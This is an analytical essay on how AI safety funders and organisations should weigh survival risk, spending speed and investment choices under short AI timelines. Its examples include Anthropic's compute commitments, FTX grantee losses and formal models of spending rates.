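The survival figures also need care, because the loss occurs only if AI does not come early. In that case, donors will see that the group spent $15 million on a campaign that achieved nothing. If the 40% chance of survival is an average of 50% when AI comes early and 33% when it doesn't, the relevant figure is 33%, and the expected loss rises from 3.3 to 3.7 units.

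Even if transformative AI arrives early, a slow takeoff could also leave a safety organisation with a lot of work in the following year. If surviving into 2029 is worth 2 units in that case, the campaign's gain falls by 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 units, from 6 to 4.9, and break-even rises to 53%.

A smaller campaign changes the result much more. Spending $7.5 million would leave $12.5 million, which covers costs until the middle of 2029. Suppose the chance of survival then falls only to 85%, and half the budget keeps 71% of the benefit, as it would if the benefit grew with the square root of spending. The gain is 0.4 × 0.71 × 6 = 1.7 units and the loss is 0.6 × 0.10 × 10 = 0.6 units. The second $7.5 million would add only 0.7 units of gain and 2.7 units of loss, so the directors should fund half the campaign if a campaign of that size can work.

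### A price on survival or a fixed limit

Under the test, if the chance of early arrival is 40%, each percentage point of survival is worth 0.6 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.06 units, and the directors can give it up for anything worth more. But a *survival constraint* caps the chance of ruin at a chosen level, however attractive the bet. If the directors accept at most a 20% chance of closing before 2029, they can fund the half-sized campaign, which carries a 15% chance, but not the full one, which carries a 60% chance.

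The price leads to better decisions than the limit when the estimates are good. If Ada is right that early arrival has a 70% chance, the limit makes the directors turn down a campaign worth 4.2 − 1.65 = 2.55 units more than it costs. The limit is also arbitrary, since nothing important changes between a 19% and a 21% chance of ruin.

But an error in the forecast distorts both the gain and the loss in the price test. Suppose the directors have convinced themselves that the chance of early arrival is 60% when the evidence supports 40%. They calculate an expected gain of 3.6 units and an expected loss of 2.2, so they approve the campaign. At 40%, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain by 0.9 units. The fixed limit would have stopped them, because it doesn't depend on the probability of early arrival.

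A fixed limit is therefore the better safeguard for leaders who misjudge their own forecasts and don't know by how much. If they knew, they could correct the forecast and keep using the price. The risk of misjudgement is greatest in a group whose founders, staff and donors all joined because they expect AI soon, since nobody there will object to the 60%.

Limits also help when an organisation makes several bets in a row. Each of five commitments with a 10% chance of ruin may look worthwhile on its own, but the organisation has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving all five. A limit on total risk over several years would stop it from taking them all on.

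The chance of ruin is an estimate, and enthusiastic leaders can bias it as easily as they can bias a forecast. So the limit works best as something an accountant can check, such as a minimum reserve. If the directors must always hold 12 months of costs in reserve, they can spend at most $10 million on the campaign in 2027, because they also need $5 million for that year's running costs and $5 million for the reserve. With a two-year reserve, the target MIRI has set itself, they can spend at most $5 million.

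A sensible arrangement is to calculate the price but obey the limit unless someone who doesn't share the forecast has checked the case for breaking it. Groups founded for a single campaign are an exception. If the founders always planned to close in 2028, closing then isn't ruin, and keeping money back would only take it away from the campaign.

### Anthropic's purchases of computing power

An AI company faces the same problem with far larger sums. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 90% chance that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. He also had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take only one to three years. Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic wasn't buying as much computing power as it could get.

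Amodei replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was running at roughly $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so the company has to order them long before it knows what its revenue will be. Amodei said that if it ordered $1 trillion a year of computing power for the end of 2027 and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

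A surprisingly small error in the growth rate would cause a much larger shortfall. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion by the end of 2027, a quarter of the bill. If the tenfold growth came one year late, revenue would be $100 billion, a tenth of the bill.

Amodei was fairly confident about the technology. He was less sure how soon customers would pay for it, which might be one or two years after the geniuses arrived, or at a stretch five. The company's survival therefore depended on when customers would pay, a different milestone from the one he was known for predicting. A safety group can make the mistake of forecasting AI capabilities carefully but merely assuming that donations will follow.

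Anthropic settled on an amount that would serve strong growth but not another full tenfold rise each year, accepting that it might have to turn customers away. Amodei described the survival constraint without giving a number, saying that "things would have to go pretty badly" for the company to be in financial trouble.

Patel objected that if the geniuses were real, Anthropic could have them work on AI research or on their own companies, whether or not existing firms wanted to hire them. He added that a rival that bought $1 trillion of computing power would gain an advantage. Amodei agreed that it would gain something but said it might go bankrupt first. Patel thought this caution fitted someone who expected trillions of dollars of value in ten years. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to imagine that AI revenue would not reach trillions of dollars before 2030.

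The survival test shows why Amodei's position can be consistent. A charity's unspent reserve is worth little once transformative AI has arrived, but an AI company has to be in business then to profit from it or influence it. If the company buys compute on the expectation that transformative AI will arrive in mid-2027 and it arrives in mid-2028, the company may go bankrupt just before the event it predicted. Bankruptcy would therefore also do the company great harm when AI arrives early, so even a strong belief in early arrival doesn't justify the largest bet.

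Companies with other income can make bolder bets. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) compares Anthropic's plans with Amazon's, which then included $200 billion of capital spending for 2026. Amazon has retail and cloud businesses to fall back on if AI revenue comes late.

Anthropic's growth since February has been close to the rate that Amodei was afraid to count on. Yu's *Claude's growth surges, but US$895 billion compute burden clouds Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, nearly twelve times the figure a year earlier. Anthropic's commitments have also grown. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that, of the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026.

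Third-quarter revenue, annualised, is about $68 billion, close to the first year's bill. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company also had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay that bill almost twice. The obligations average about $106 billion a year through 2030, so revenue would have to rise by more than half to cover them alone. That is far less than tenfold growth, so Amodei's margin of safety looks real, but it would disappear if growth stopped.

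Anthropic's growth could stop quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay much of its compute bill however little its customers use, while many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic offers lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

Some of Anthropic's own contracts are flexible too. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) counted $213.8 billion of arrangements that either depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or include a right to terminate. Two agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, can be ended on 90 days' notice. Such terms lower the risk of ruin, but SpaceX can give notice as well, possibly before Anthropic's replacement capacity is ready. Short-term capacity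 also costs more. Anthropic gives customers discounts and pays suppliers higher prices to protect its survival, much as the directors would run a smaller campaign to protect theirs.

### Organisations that grew on FTX money

The FTX Future Fund's grantees lost their funding because FTX went bankrupt, which had nothing to do with AI timelines. Bankman-Fried's exchange had launched the fund in February 2022, and the fund aimed to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments. When FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund's staff resigned and warned grantees that the fund would probably not honour its commitments.

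Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reported on some of the recipients. Korbinian Kettnaker began a four-year doctorate at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived when FTX collapsed. His college gave him until the end of January to find other money, but he couldn't and left on 1 February.

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can order recipients to return payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy. One American recipient of more than $150,000 was trying to give it back before anyone demanded it. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen people with grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him, and that FTX had two years to make a claim. During that time, a grantee couldn't be sure how much of its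 money it would keep.

Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, later pointed to a court examiner's finding that FTX's administrators had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court. The administrators started with the largest donations, but many people with grants under $50,000 also received letters asking for the money back.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, shows how such a loss can affect an organisation for years. Lightcone's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* recounts that FTX encouraged the organisation to expand aggressively, but never paid directly for Lightcone's largest project, a conference campus in Berkeley called Lighthaven. Lightcone bought the property for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million on renovations.

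After the collapse, Lightcone returned around half of its Future Fund money and spent another 15% on legal fees, which left it with about 35%. Its head spent most of a year's energy on the legal defence. Donors provided $1.7 million for the settlement, but part of this was an advance on later gifts. One donor planned to halve his later gifts until the reductions totalled $1.29 million.

Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million, both because of FTX and because Open Philanthropy stopped funding it, largely over concerns about reputation. But the mortgage on the campus still cost $1 million a year in interest. The campus brought in $1.8 million of revenue in 2024 instead of the projected $1 million, but upkeep cost twice as much as expected, so the shortfall was the $800,000 Lightcone had planned for. In December 2025, Lightcone expected to close if it raised less than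 $1.4 million for the following year.

Other donors replaced part of what FTX had promised. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help, and it eventually gave $753,162 to support individuals through career changes, in addition to its grants to organisations. But it also paused most new grants for the long-term future while it reconsidered its plans. It still honoured existing commitments and made exceptions for urgent cases.

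When a donor to many groups fails, they all look for money at once, and the remaining donors become more cautious. It may be reasonable for the directors to assume that others would replace half their lost work if only their organisation closes. But if it closes because a donor to the whole field has disappeared, the groups that might have taken over its work will be in trouble too.

Some organisations avoided the danger by refusing the money. The founder of Our World in Data, a research site, told Fortune (2022) that its trustees had declined a Future Fund grant after making checks. The site had less to spend as a result, but it had no grant to return.

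### Credibility after a missed date

An organisation can also lose the trust that makes people listen to it. Ord warns in the Forethought essay that if a named year passes without incident, people may dismiss everyone who mentioned it and their wider community. Academics who name a year may mean a median, but most people take it as a deadline. Ord expects some of this dismissal in 2027, because so many people have heard of *AI 2027* and so many news outlets presented it as a firm prediction.

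Lightcone, which helped build the scenario's website, reported more than 9 million views by the end of 2025 and guessed that about 100 million people had read or watched something based on the scenario. Few of them will have seen the later updates. The authors had published broad probability distributions, so even giving probabilities instead of a date offers limited protection once a scenario has a year in its title.

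People who remember the scenario's superintelligence may also think the forecast for 2027 has failed even if it comes true. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher that year, but such a system could appear inside a company with little visible effect on daily life.

It is less clear how much trust an organisation would lose if its forecast year passed without the predicted event. Ord's view on this is a prediction rather than a measurement. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier again, and its November update still made news as far away as China. This is some evidence that an audience can forgive a revised forecast, but readers may be more forgiving of a revision made before the forecast date than of silence once it has passed.

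Vagueness has drawbacks too. Lightcone thought the dates in *AI 2027* were too early but still believed the project had probably helped the world a lot, because its concrete story made people think about powerful AI. A cautious report with no dates might have been safer for its authors' reputations, but it might also have reached far fewer people.

The directors can put rough numbers on this choice. Suppose naming 2028 in all their publicity would win enough attention to add 1 unit of good if AI comes early. At a 40% chance of early AI, the expected gain is 0.4 units. If they refuse the campaign, the expected value of their later work is 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 = 5.7 units. Naming the year is therefore a bad bet if a missed prediction would reduce their later influence by more than 7%.

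A failed bet may do more damage than the organisation itself suffers, because other groups can be harmed too. If one organisation spends its reserve, others still have theirs. But if its failed prediction makes legislators stop listening to AI safety groups in general, no other group can easily take over its work. Each group has a reason to name a dramatic date, since it gets most of the attention and bears only part of the damage.

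### Warning signs

A fixed cost is a sign of danger if the organisation can pay it only when its forecast is right. Payments on debt, long leases and contracts with no exit clause continue after the date forecast for transformative AI, as Lightcone's mortgage did after its funding fell. The directors can add up the payments the organisation would still owe in January 2029 if transformative AI had not arrived, and compare the total with the money it would have left.

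Relying on a single large donor also puts an organisation's survival at risk. The directors should recalculate its chance of survival as if that donor were to leave tomorrow, and exclude promised grants until the money arrives. A second donor adds little protection if the same event would ruin both, for instance because they hold the same AI shares.

The campaign also has no plan for 2028, when the reserve would be empty. The directors should ask the campaigners for a budget for that year, and for a plan to hand over staff, data and unfinished research if no new donations come. If keeping back $1 million for the handover allowed other groups to take over half the lost work, the expected loss would fall from 3.3 units to 1.65. A $14 million campaign would then pass the price test, but its 60% chance of ruin would still be three times the directors' limit.

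## How fast a funder should spend, and how it should invest the rest

A reserve keeps an organisation running but does no other good until someone spends it. If the directors and their funders spend too slowly, transformative AI may arrive while most of their money is still in the bank. If they spend too fast, they will fund mediocre projects this year and be unable to afford better ones in 2030.

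### A two-period model

Suppose a funder spends a share *s* of its money now, meaning by the end of 2028, and invests the rest, which grows by a factor *g*. With probability *p*, AI arrives before the funder can use these savings, and they are wasted. If the good done in each period grows as spending to the power η, as in the rule for dividing effort between scenarios, the expected total is

*s*^η + (1 − *p*)[*g*(1 − *s*)]^η.

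Setting the derivative to zero gives the best split:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = [(1 − *p*)*g*^η]^(−1/(1−η)).

If η = 0.3 and savings grow by half, a funder who thinks *p* is 40% should spend about 64% of its money now, and one who thinks *p* is 10% should spend 49%. Higher investment returns reduce these shares only modestly. If savings tripled instead, the first funder would still spend 56% now, because three times the money does only 1.39 times as much good.

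The result depends more on η. The table assumes that *p* is 40%.

| How the good grows with money | Spend now if savings grow by half | Spend now if savings triple | Growth that would justify saving half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmically | 63% | 63% | No growth is enough |
| η = 0.3 | 64% | 56% | 5.5-fold |
| η = 0.5 | 65% | 48% | 2.8-fold |
| η = 0.9 | 81% | 1% | 1.8-fold |
| In proportion to money | 100% | 0 | 1.7-fold |

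A large funder belongs in the upper rows of the table and a small donor near the bottom. If both expect their savings to triple, the large funder should spend more than half now, while the small donor should apparently save everything. But the small donor's case changes if other people's money is growing too.

Under this model, the directors would spend about $12.7 million, or 64% of their $20 million, by the end of 2028. Running costs will take $10 million of that, leaving $2.7 million for the campaign. Even the half-sized campaign, at $7.5 million, would bring total spending to $17.5 million, so it fits the model only if the directors can count on about $7.5 million in new donations.

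The model includes only one later date for spending, but the funder could also set money aside for after 2035. Under the planning probabilities, there is a 25% chance that AI will still not have arrived by then. If savings have grown 2.25-fold by that point, the best split is to spend 57% by the end of 2028, 32% from 2029 and 11% from 2036.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

In October 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a far more detailed model. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagined a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder can buy research, which includes knowledge and trained researchers, or influence over the companies that build AGI. Three equations describe how money (*M*), research (*R*) and influence (*I*) change over time. With the inputs that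 Cook chose, they are

*M*′ = *rM* − *x*_R − *x*_I

*R*′ = *x*_R^0.3 − 0.03*R*

*I*′ = *c*(*t*) × *x*_I^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

A prime marks a rate of change, and *x*_R and *x*_I are yearly spending on research and influence. Unspent money grows at a rate *r*, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Research loses 3% of its value each year as it goes out of date. Influence fades faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years, because the companies a funder influences may fall behind. Influence also becomes more expensive as others compete for it, which the factor *c*(*t*) represents. This factor starts at 1 in 2015, falls to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually reaches 0.02, when influence costs fifty times as much as in 2015.

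Research and influence combine into a single number for preparedness,

*S* = [γ*R*^ρ + (1 − γ)*I*^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where γ sets their relative importance and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The chance of success then follows an S-shaped curve,

*Q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀))).

The post's technical section omits the reciprocal and prints *Q* as 1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)), which would give probabilities above 100% that fall as preparedness rises. A simplified version elsewhere in the post has the right form. Finally, the funder averages *Q* over the possible arrival dates of AGI, discounting by 2% a year for the chance that another disaster makes the work useless.

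A funder should spend quickly if doing so can get them to the steep middle of this curve before AGI arrives. Otherwise, they may do better to save and hope that AGI arrives late.

The table gives the best share of the funder's capital to spend each year up to 2030, followed by the gain over spending a constant 4% a year.

| How hard it is to make AGI safe | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
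|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (gain 38%) | 18% (gain 18%) | 15% (gain 12%) |
| Medium | 30% (gain 39%) | 12% (gain 15%) | 10% (gain 12%) |
| Hard | 35% (gain 12%) | 8% (gain 6%) | 5% (gain 2%) |

All these rates are above the 1–3% a year that the field was then spending. The gains are less consistent. The post's summary puts them at 15–50% over the field's projected spending, although several in its own table are smaller. Compared with spending only the investment returns, the gain was usually 5–15%. These gains are relative. With the standard inputs, the discounted chance of success was about 32%, so a 15% gain is worth roughly four percentage points. That is a lot if the alternative is catastrophe, but ten times as much money would have raised the discounted chance of success to 67%.

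The model can include a warning period, which Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm. The funder learns that AGI is, say, six months away and spends what it can. The result improved by 36% if the funder could spend 10% of its money in those six months, and by 56% if it could spend 20% over a year. Somewhat surprisingly, the prospect of a warning also favoured faster spending beforehand.

The figures for the warning period are unreliable because they depend on the unit of money. Research spending has an exponent of 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it, so counting in dollars instead of millions of dollars multiplies the value of spending before the warning by 63 and the value of spending after it by only 2. The results in the table are not affected because they assume no warning.

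### What happened to the inputs

Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion of wealth within effective altruism in October 2022 and assumed that at least $4 billion of it was for AI safety. Bankman-Fried held $17 billion of the total. He lost it within weeks, and many organisations lost grants they were relying on.

Taking out Bankman-Fried's money cuts the total by more than half and sharply lowers the assumed growth rate. Cook and Corlouer started from about $10 billion in 2015, and without the FTX fortune that sum had grown by only 6 or 7% a year, not 20%. Slower growth and a smaller fortune both favoured slower spending in the model. But the model assumes wealth grows smoothly, so it can't represent the risk that one donor's fortune disappears. That risk is a reason to spend that donor's money sooner, if it is honestly earned.

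In late November, Cook added a test that drew nearly all the inputs at random, including investment returns that could be negative, to find spending schedules that work well across many possible worlds. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage schedule was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. This test is more useful to a funder with little faith in any single set of inputs, though Cook used few samples and wanted others to rerun it with their own.

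The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook thought about some of them for only five minutes. Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was its poor treatment of outside research, especially for long timelines. If universities would solve much of the problem anyway, a funder's spending schedule matters less. The model also leaves out the possibilities that influence could delay AGI and that AI could speed up safety research. Its numerical method doesn't always find the best schedule.

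Michael Dickens had built a simpler model, in which a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, and found lower rates. With a median date of 2050, the spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. With a median only ten years away, it is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that.

Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what money is worth after AGI. In Dickens's model, a funder who survives AGI can do more good with the money left over, so spending it earlier means giving up some of that good, even if AGI comes soon. An earlier draft gave leftover money no value and favoured spending a much larger share. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about making AGI go well, and so has no reason to have money left at the end.

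The directors' forecast is shorter than any timeline in either model. They give transformative AI a 40% chance within two years, while Cook and Corlouer's shortest timeline gave AGI a 25% chance within about five. Spending 64% of a reserve in two years means spending roughly 40% of what remains each year, slightly above the top of Cook and Corlouer's range. A safety organisation also has assets such as skills and trust, which grow if it doesn't draw on them. In a second model, Cook and Corlouer treat using these up as a kind of spending, and recommend 5–10% a year if the median forecast for AGI is 2030. Staff can't work at emergency pace for long, even if there is money to fund it.

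### How much money there is in 2026

A mid-2026 estimate on LessWrong puts donations to AI safety nonprofits at about $1.6 billion this year, growing 1.6-fold a year. Three quarters of this year's total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient also supports many other causes, and *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that it is on track to give away $2 billion in total.

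Far more money may be coming. Anthropic (2026) completed its sale of shares to the public on 20 November at $83 each. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company was worth $1.5 trillion when trading began. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

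None of this money is guaranteed. Less than a month before the offering, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the same pledge at the last private share price. Its value rose by about 40% in a few weeks and could fall as quickly. The company's filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the share price determines how much the founders' giving, the fund and a scheme that matches employees' donations up to three to one are worth.

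The other large source is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the two companies would create about $370 billion of charitable assets. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that giving away a tenth of this each year would mean spending around $40 billion annually, or four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

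A tenth is an unusually high rate. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich tells Berger that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1–1.5% a year. At 1.5%, $370 billion would produce less than $6 billion a year in donations, compared with about $19 billion at the 5% that American law requires of private foundations. Donors can also take their tax deduction at once by putting money into a donor-advised fund, an account with no deadline for passing it on to charities. Reich calls these funds a scandal. Berger is less worried because he believes they pay out around 20% a year on average, but Reich replies that an average can hide accounts that pay out almost nothing.

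Reich also thinks the estimate could be too low. If donors believe AGI will bring abundance in 10 or 20 years, they have good reason to spend before then, because fewer causes will need charity afterwards.

Only some of the money will go to AI safety. Forum estimates of the total available for it range from about $40 billion to more than $100 billion at today's value. At those totals, $1.6 billion a year is a spending rate of 1.6% to 4%, about the rate that Cook and Corlouer thought too low in 2022. But nobody can yet spend most of the new wealth, so this low rate isn't entirely a choice.

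### How much the field can use

Organisations can't immediately turn more money into more good work. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models how quickly they could absorb it. In the main scenario, the money available for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion of the 2028 money. About $20 billion in unspent funding accumulates by 2032, and organisations can't use a full year's funding until 2033.

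The size of this backlog depends on the estimate of AI safety giving in 2025. PierreChuzeville put it at $0.22 billion, but other estimates of recent giving are five to seven times as high. In the scenario, organisations use about four times as much money in 2028 as in 2025. If they had started from $1 billion, the same growth would let them use over $4 billion of the $6.84 billion, and the backlog would be much smaller. The scenario also leaves out most of the employees' donations, which could start to arrive in 2027.

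Even so, hiring experienced managers and building trust with officials take time. The directors' probabilities imply a 75% chance that transformative AI arrives before 2036, so money that can't be spent until 2033 may well come too late.

### Giving before the new money arrives

According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biological detection project at the nonprofit SecureBio, reasoned in December 2025 that a donor's money is worth more now if the charities they care about will soon receive much more from others. Suppose a charity will get $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or split it evenly between the two years. Moving the second $100,000 forward adds 9% to this year's budget and takes only 1% from next year's.

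For a small donor, saving is better than giving now only if

(1 − *p*) × *g* × (*F*₁/*F*₂)^(1−η) > 1,

where *F*₁ is what everyone spends on the problem now and *F*₂ is what they will spend later. If spending rises tenfold and η is 0.3, a dollar does five times as much good now as it will later. The donor's savings would have to grow fivefold just to keep up, or more than eightfold if there is also a 40% chance that AI arrives first. This is why the small donor in the first table shouldn't save everything merely because AI shares might triple.

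Early money can also make later money more useful. Coefficient helped Redwood Research get started and gave it a further $36 million in November 2025. Redwood works on controlling AI systems, and when a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse the breach. If Coefficient had waited to see which organisations would be needed in 2026, Redwood might not have existed.

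Some groups may never get much from the new donors, however much those donors give in total. Transformer reports that METR does not take money from AI companies or their executives, and that little Anthropic wealth is likely to reach organisations such as MIRI and PauseAI, which want AI development to stop. These groups may remain good places for donors with no ties to the industry to give, even after the new money arrives. The directors' campaign for emergency safeguards could also struggle to raise money from the new donors, because the safeguards would restrict companies in which those donors hold shares.

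However, the new wealth may not arrive, because Anthropic's shares could collapse or its employees could decide to keep their money. A small donor who has given everything by then will have nothing left for organisations whose expected funding fell through. A donor can reduce this risk by giving most of the money early and keeping a little in reserve.

### Saving for the takeoff

MacAskill takes almost the opposite view of large fortunes. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (July 2026), he and Davidson discuss the case for spending most charitable money during the takeoff. They think a philanthropist who expects transformative AI might earn ten to a hundred times their original investment by then. AI workers could also remove the main limit on spending, the difficulty of hiring good people.

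This changes the meaning of *p* in the two-period model, because savings become useless only if AI arrives too fast for anyone to spend them. The directors put the chance of an early arrival with a fast takeoff at 24%. If they could use their savings in a slow takeoff, *p* would fall from 40% to 24%, and the share to spend now would fall from 64% to 55%.

Much larger returns would justify more saving. In a draft that Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, describes, MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away only 5% before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks 30–50% would be better. The two-period model shows what each side might have to believe, if *p* is 24%:

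| How the good grows with money | Spend now if savings grow tenfold | Spend now if savings grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.3 | 36% | 17% |
| η = 0.5 | 15% | 2% |

Savings would have to grow about 2,400-fold to justify spending only 5% now if η = 0.3, or 33-fold if η = 0.5. MacAskill's figure is therefore justified only if investments grow enormously and a funder can spend large sums without a steep fall in what each extra dollar achieves. He thinks AI workers might make that spending possible. Cook and Corlouer instead guessed that a funder could spend only about 10% of its money during a six-month warning, and that additional money would then buy very little research because only a few people inside the AI companies would have the necessary access.

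Carol N's main objection to waiting is that everyone else's money will grow too. In her example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year provides half of all funding. If the donor waits and the money grows tenfold, the $100 billion a year now held in AI shares will also grow tenfold, and the donor's $10 billion will be 1% of a trillion. She also argues that organisations need years to grow and that donors need practice. Some opportunities will pass, such as the elections that will decide who governs the United States during a takeoff. She wrote for Manifund, a platform that distributes donations and would benefit from faster giving, but her arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

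A commenter under Carol N's essay quotes Mowshowitz, who calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". Mowshowitz argues that by the time the savings are ready, either humanity will have lost, or money will be plentiful and the best moments to use it will have passed. Carol N replies that MacAskill worries less about extinction than Mowshowitz does and more about which of many possible futures we get if humanity survives. For someone with those priorities, money during the takeoff is worth more.

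MacAskill and Davidson raise several difficulties themselves. Donors' values may drift while they wait, though they could prevent this by giving the money irrevocably to an independent foundation. Too much money could attract fraudsters. MacAskill also worries that people may learn to give well only through years of trial and error, which no number of AI workers could shorten. Both agree that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

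A charity with $10 billion might also find nobody willing to sell it computing power during a takeoff, when AI companies would have good reason to keep scarce chips for their own research. A funder could reduce this risk by negotiating contracts in advance, but there has been little work on how to do this. The LessWrong author who estimated giving at $1.6 billion thinks $1 million given to safety nonprofits now does almost four times as much good as $1 million saved to buy computing power, or one and a half times as much if the savings are invested very well. They still favour saving most of a very large fortune, because nonprofits could use only about $7 billion, at today's value, before superintelligence.

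I think that is the best argument for saving. A foundation with $50 billion should fund every good safety project it can find, but it will probably still have most of its money left, so it needs a plan for the takeoff. An organisation with $20 million won't run out of good projects to fund.

### AI shares as a match and as a concentration

AI shares are an attractive place for a safety funder to hold its savings because they will probably rise if transformative AI looks close, when the funder may most want money. They will probably fall if AI disappoints and the work becomes less urgent. Government bonds give the funder the same amount in either case.

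Suppose there is a 40% chance of a boom, in which AI shares triple, and a 60% chance of a bust, in which they lose 60% of their value. A funder with $10 million in shares would end up with $30 million in a boom or $4 million in a bust, an average of $14.4 million. The same money in a safe asset that earns nothing would stay at $10 million, so the shares do better on average.

But most of the field's money is already in AI shares. Every other donor's fortune triples in the boom and shrinks by 60% in the bust, and an extra dollar achieves less when other donors have more to spend. If η is 0.3 and the field spends in proportion to its wealth, an extra dollar achieves 0.46 times as much in the boom as it does now, and 1.90 times as much in the bust.

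| | Good per dollar in the boom, times its 40% chance | Good per dollar in the bust, times its 60% chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 0.4 × 3 × 0.46 = 0.56 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 1.90 = 0.46 | 1.01 |
| Safe asset | 0.4 × 1 × 0.46 = 0.19 | 0.6 × 1 × 1.90 = 1.14 | 1.32 |

(The totals use unrounded figures.)

The safe asset does about 30% more good, even though AI shares earn 44% on average. For the shares to do more good, a dollar would have to do at least 1.84 times as much good in the boom as in the bust when the field has the same amount of money in both. The directors' leverage for early arrival is only 1.5 times that for middle arrival, so if a boom means early arrival, they should leave AI shares to others. A funder in a field with no AI wealth might reasonably buy them.

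AI shares may also fail to provide money when a funder needs it most. AI could arrive so suddenly that the funder has no time to sell, or a government could seize or freeze the gains. Shares could also crash while AI is progressing fast, for example if customers take longer to pay than Amodei hopes, leaving the funder short of money just when the danger is greatest. Mowshowitz objects that buying AI shares also helps, if only slightly, to speed up the development a safety funder is worried about. And a group that campaigns for limits on AI companies while owning their shares has a conflict of interest that its opponents will point out.

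Employees and early investors have the most concentrated holdings and the least freedom to change them. Once Anthropic's staff can sell their shares, those who plan to give to AI safety have a strong reason to sell and invest elsewhere, because their donations will be needed most if Anthropic fails.

### Investing with borrowed money

In mid-2026, the same LessWrong author argued for going further. AI companies made up about 4% of the world's wealth, the author wrote, and might make up 60% by the time of superintelligence, so the average AI investment would grow 15-fold as a share of world wealth. A philanthropist who chose investments more shrewdly, borrowed money to invest and paid no taxes might expect 400-fold growth. The author called the estimate unstable and said that some AI hedge funds had recently grown about fivefold a year.

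The forecast about AI accounts for a factor of only 15 in the 400. The remaining factor of about 27 has to come from borrowing and from doing better than other AI investors. Critics doubted the hedge funds' figures. They also doubted that such returns could last, since few funds can invest hundreds of billions of dollars as profitably as they invested the first billion, and some of the gains may go to new private companies that outsiders can't invest in. Their most serious objection was that borrowing can lead to total loss even if events differ only slightly from what the investor expects.

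A simple example supports the critics. Suppose AI shares double in a good year and halve in a bad one, and 60% of years are good. Ignoring interest, an investor who borrows a dollar for every dollar they own gains 200% in a good year and loses everything in a bad one.

| After five years | No borrowing | One dollar borrowed for each dollar owned |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | 5.4-fold | 18.9-fold |
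| Three good years and two bad | 2-fold | Nothing |
| Chance of losing everything | 0 | 92% |
| Good done at η = 0.3, compared with holding cash | 1.36 | 0.40 |

As with stakes far above the Kelly share, the borrower's high average comes from rare luck. The borrower has an 8% chance of five good years in a row, which would turn each dollar into $243. Borrowing 50 cents per dollar avoids total loss here, but at η = 0.3 it still does slightly less good than not borrowing.

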